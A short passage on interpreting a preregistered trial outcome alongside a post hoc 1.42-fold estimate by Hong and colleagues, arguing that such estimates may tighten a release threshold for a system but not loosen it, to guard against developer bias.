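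The laboratory trial shows how useful it can be to have both a main outcome and a post hoc estimate. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began, so readers know that they didn't pick it to suit the results. They labelled the 1.42-fold estimate as post hoc, so readers can give it less weight without ignoring it.

The estimate and the verdict may also support different actions. If a system stays below the line but the estimate indicates that it is probably very harmful, it would be foolish to release it just because the rule allows it. But if the developer can overrule the line whenever its own estimate is reassuring, the line no longer protects anyone from the developer's bias. One solution is to let an estimate add restrictions but not remove them. This would cause some extra false alarms, and a developer whose system was wrongly restricted would have to wait for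 someone else to revise the line.
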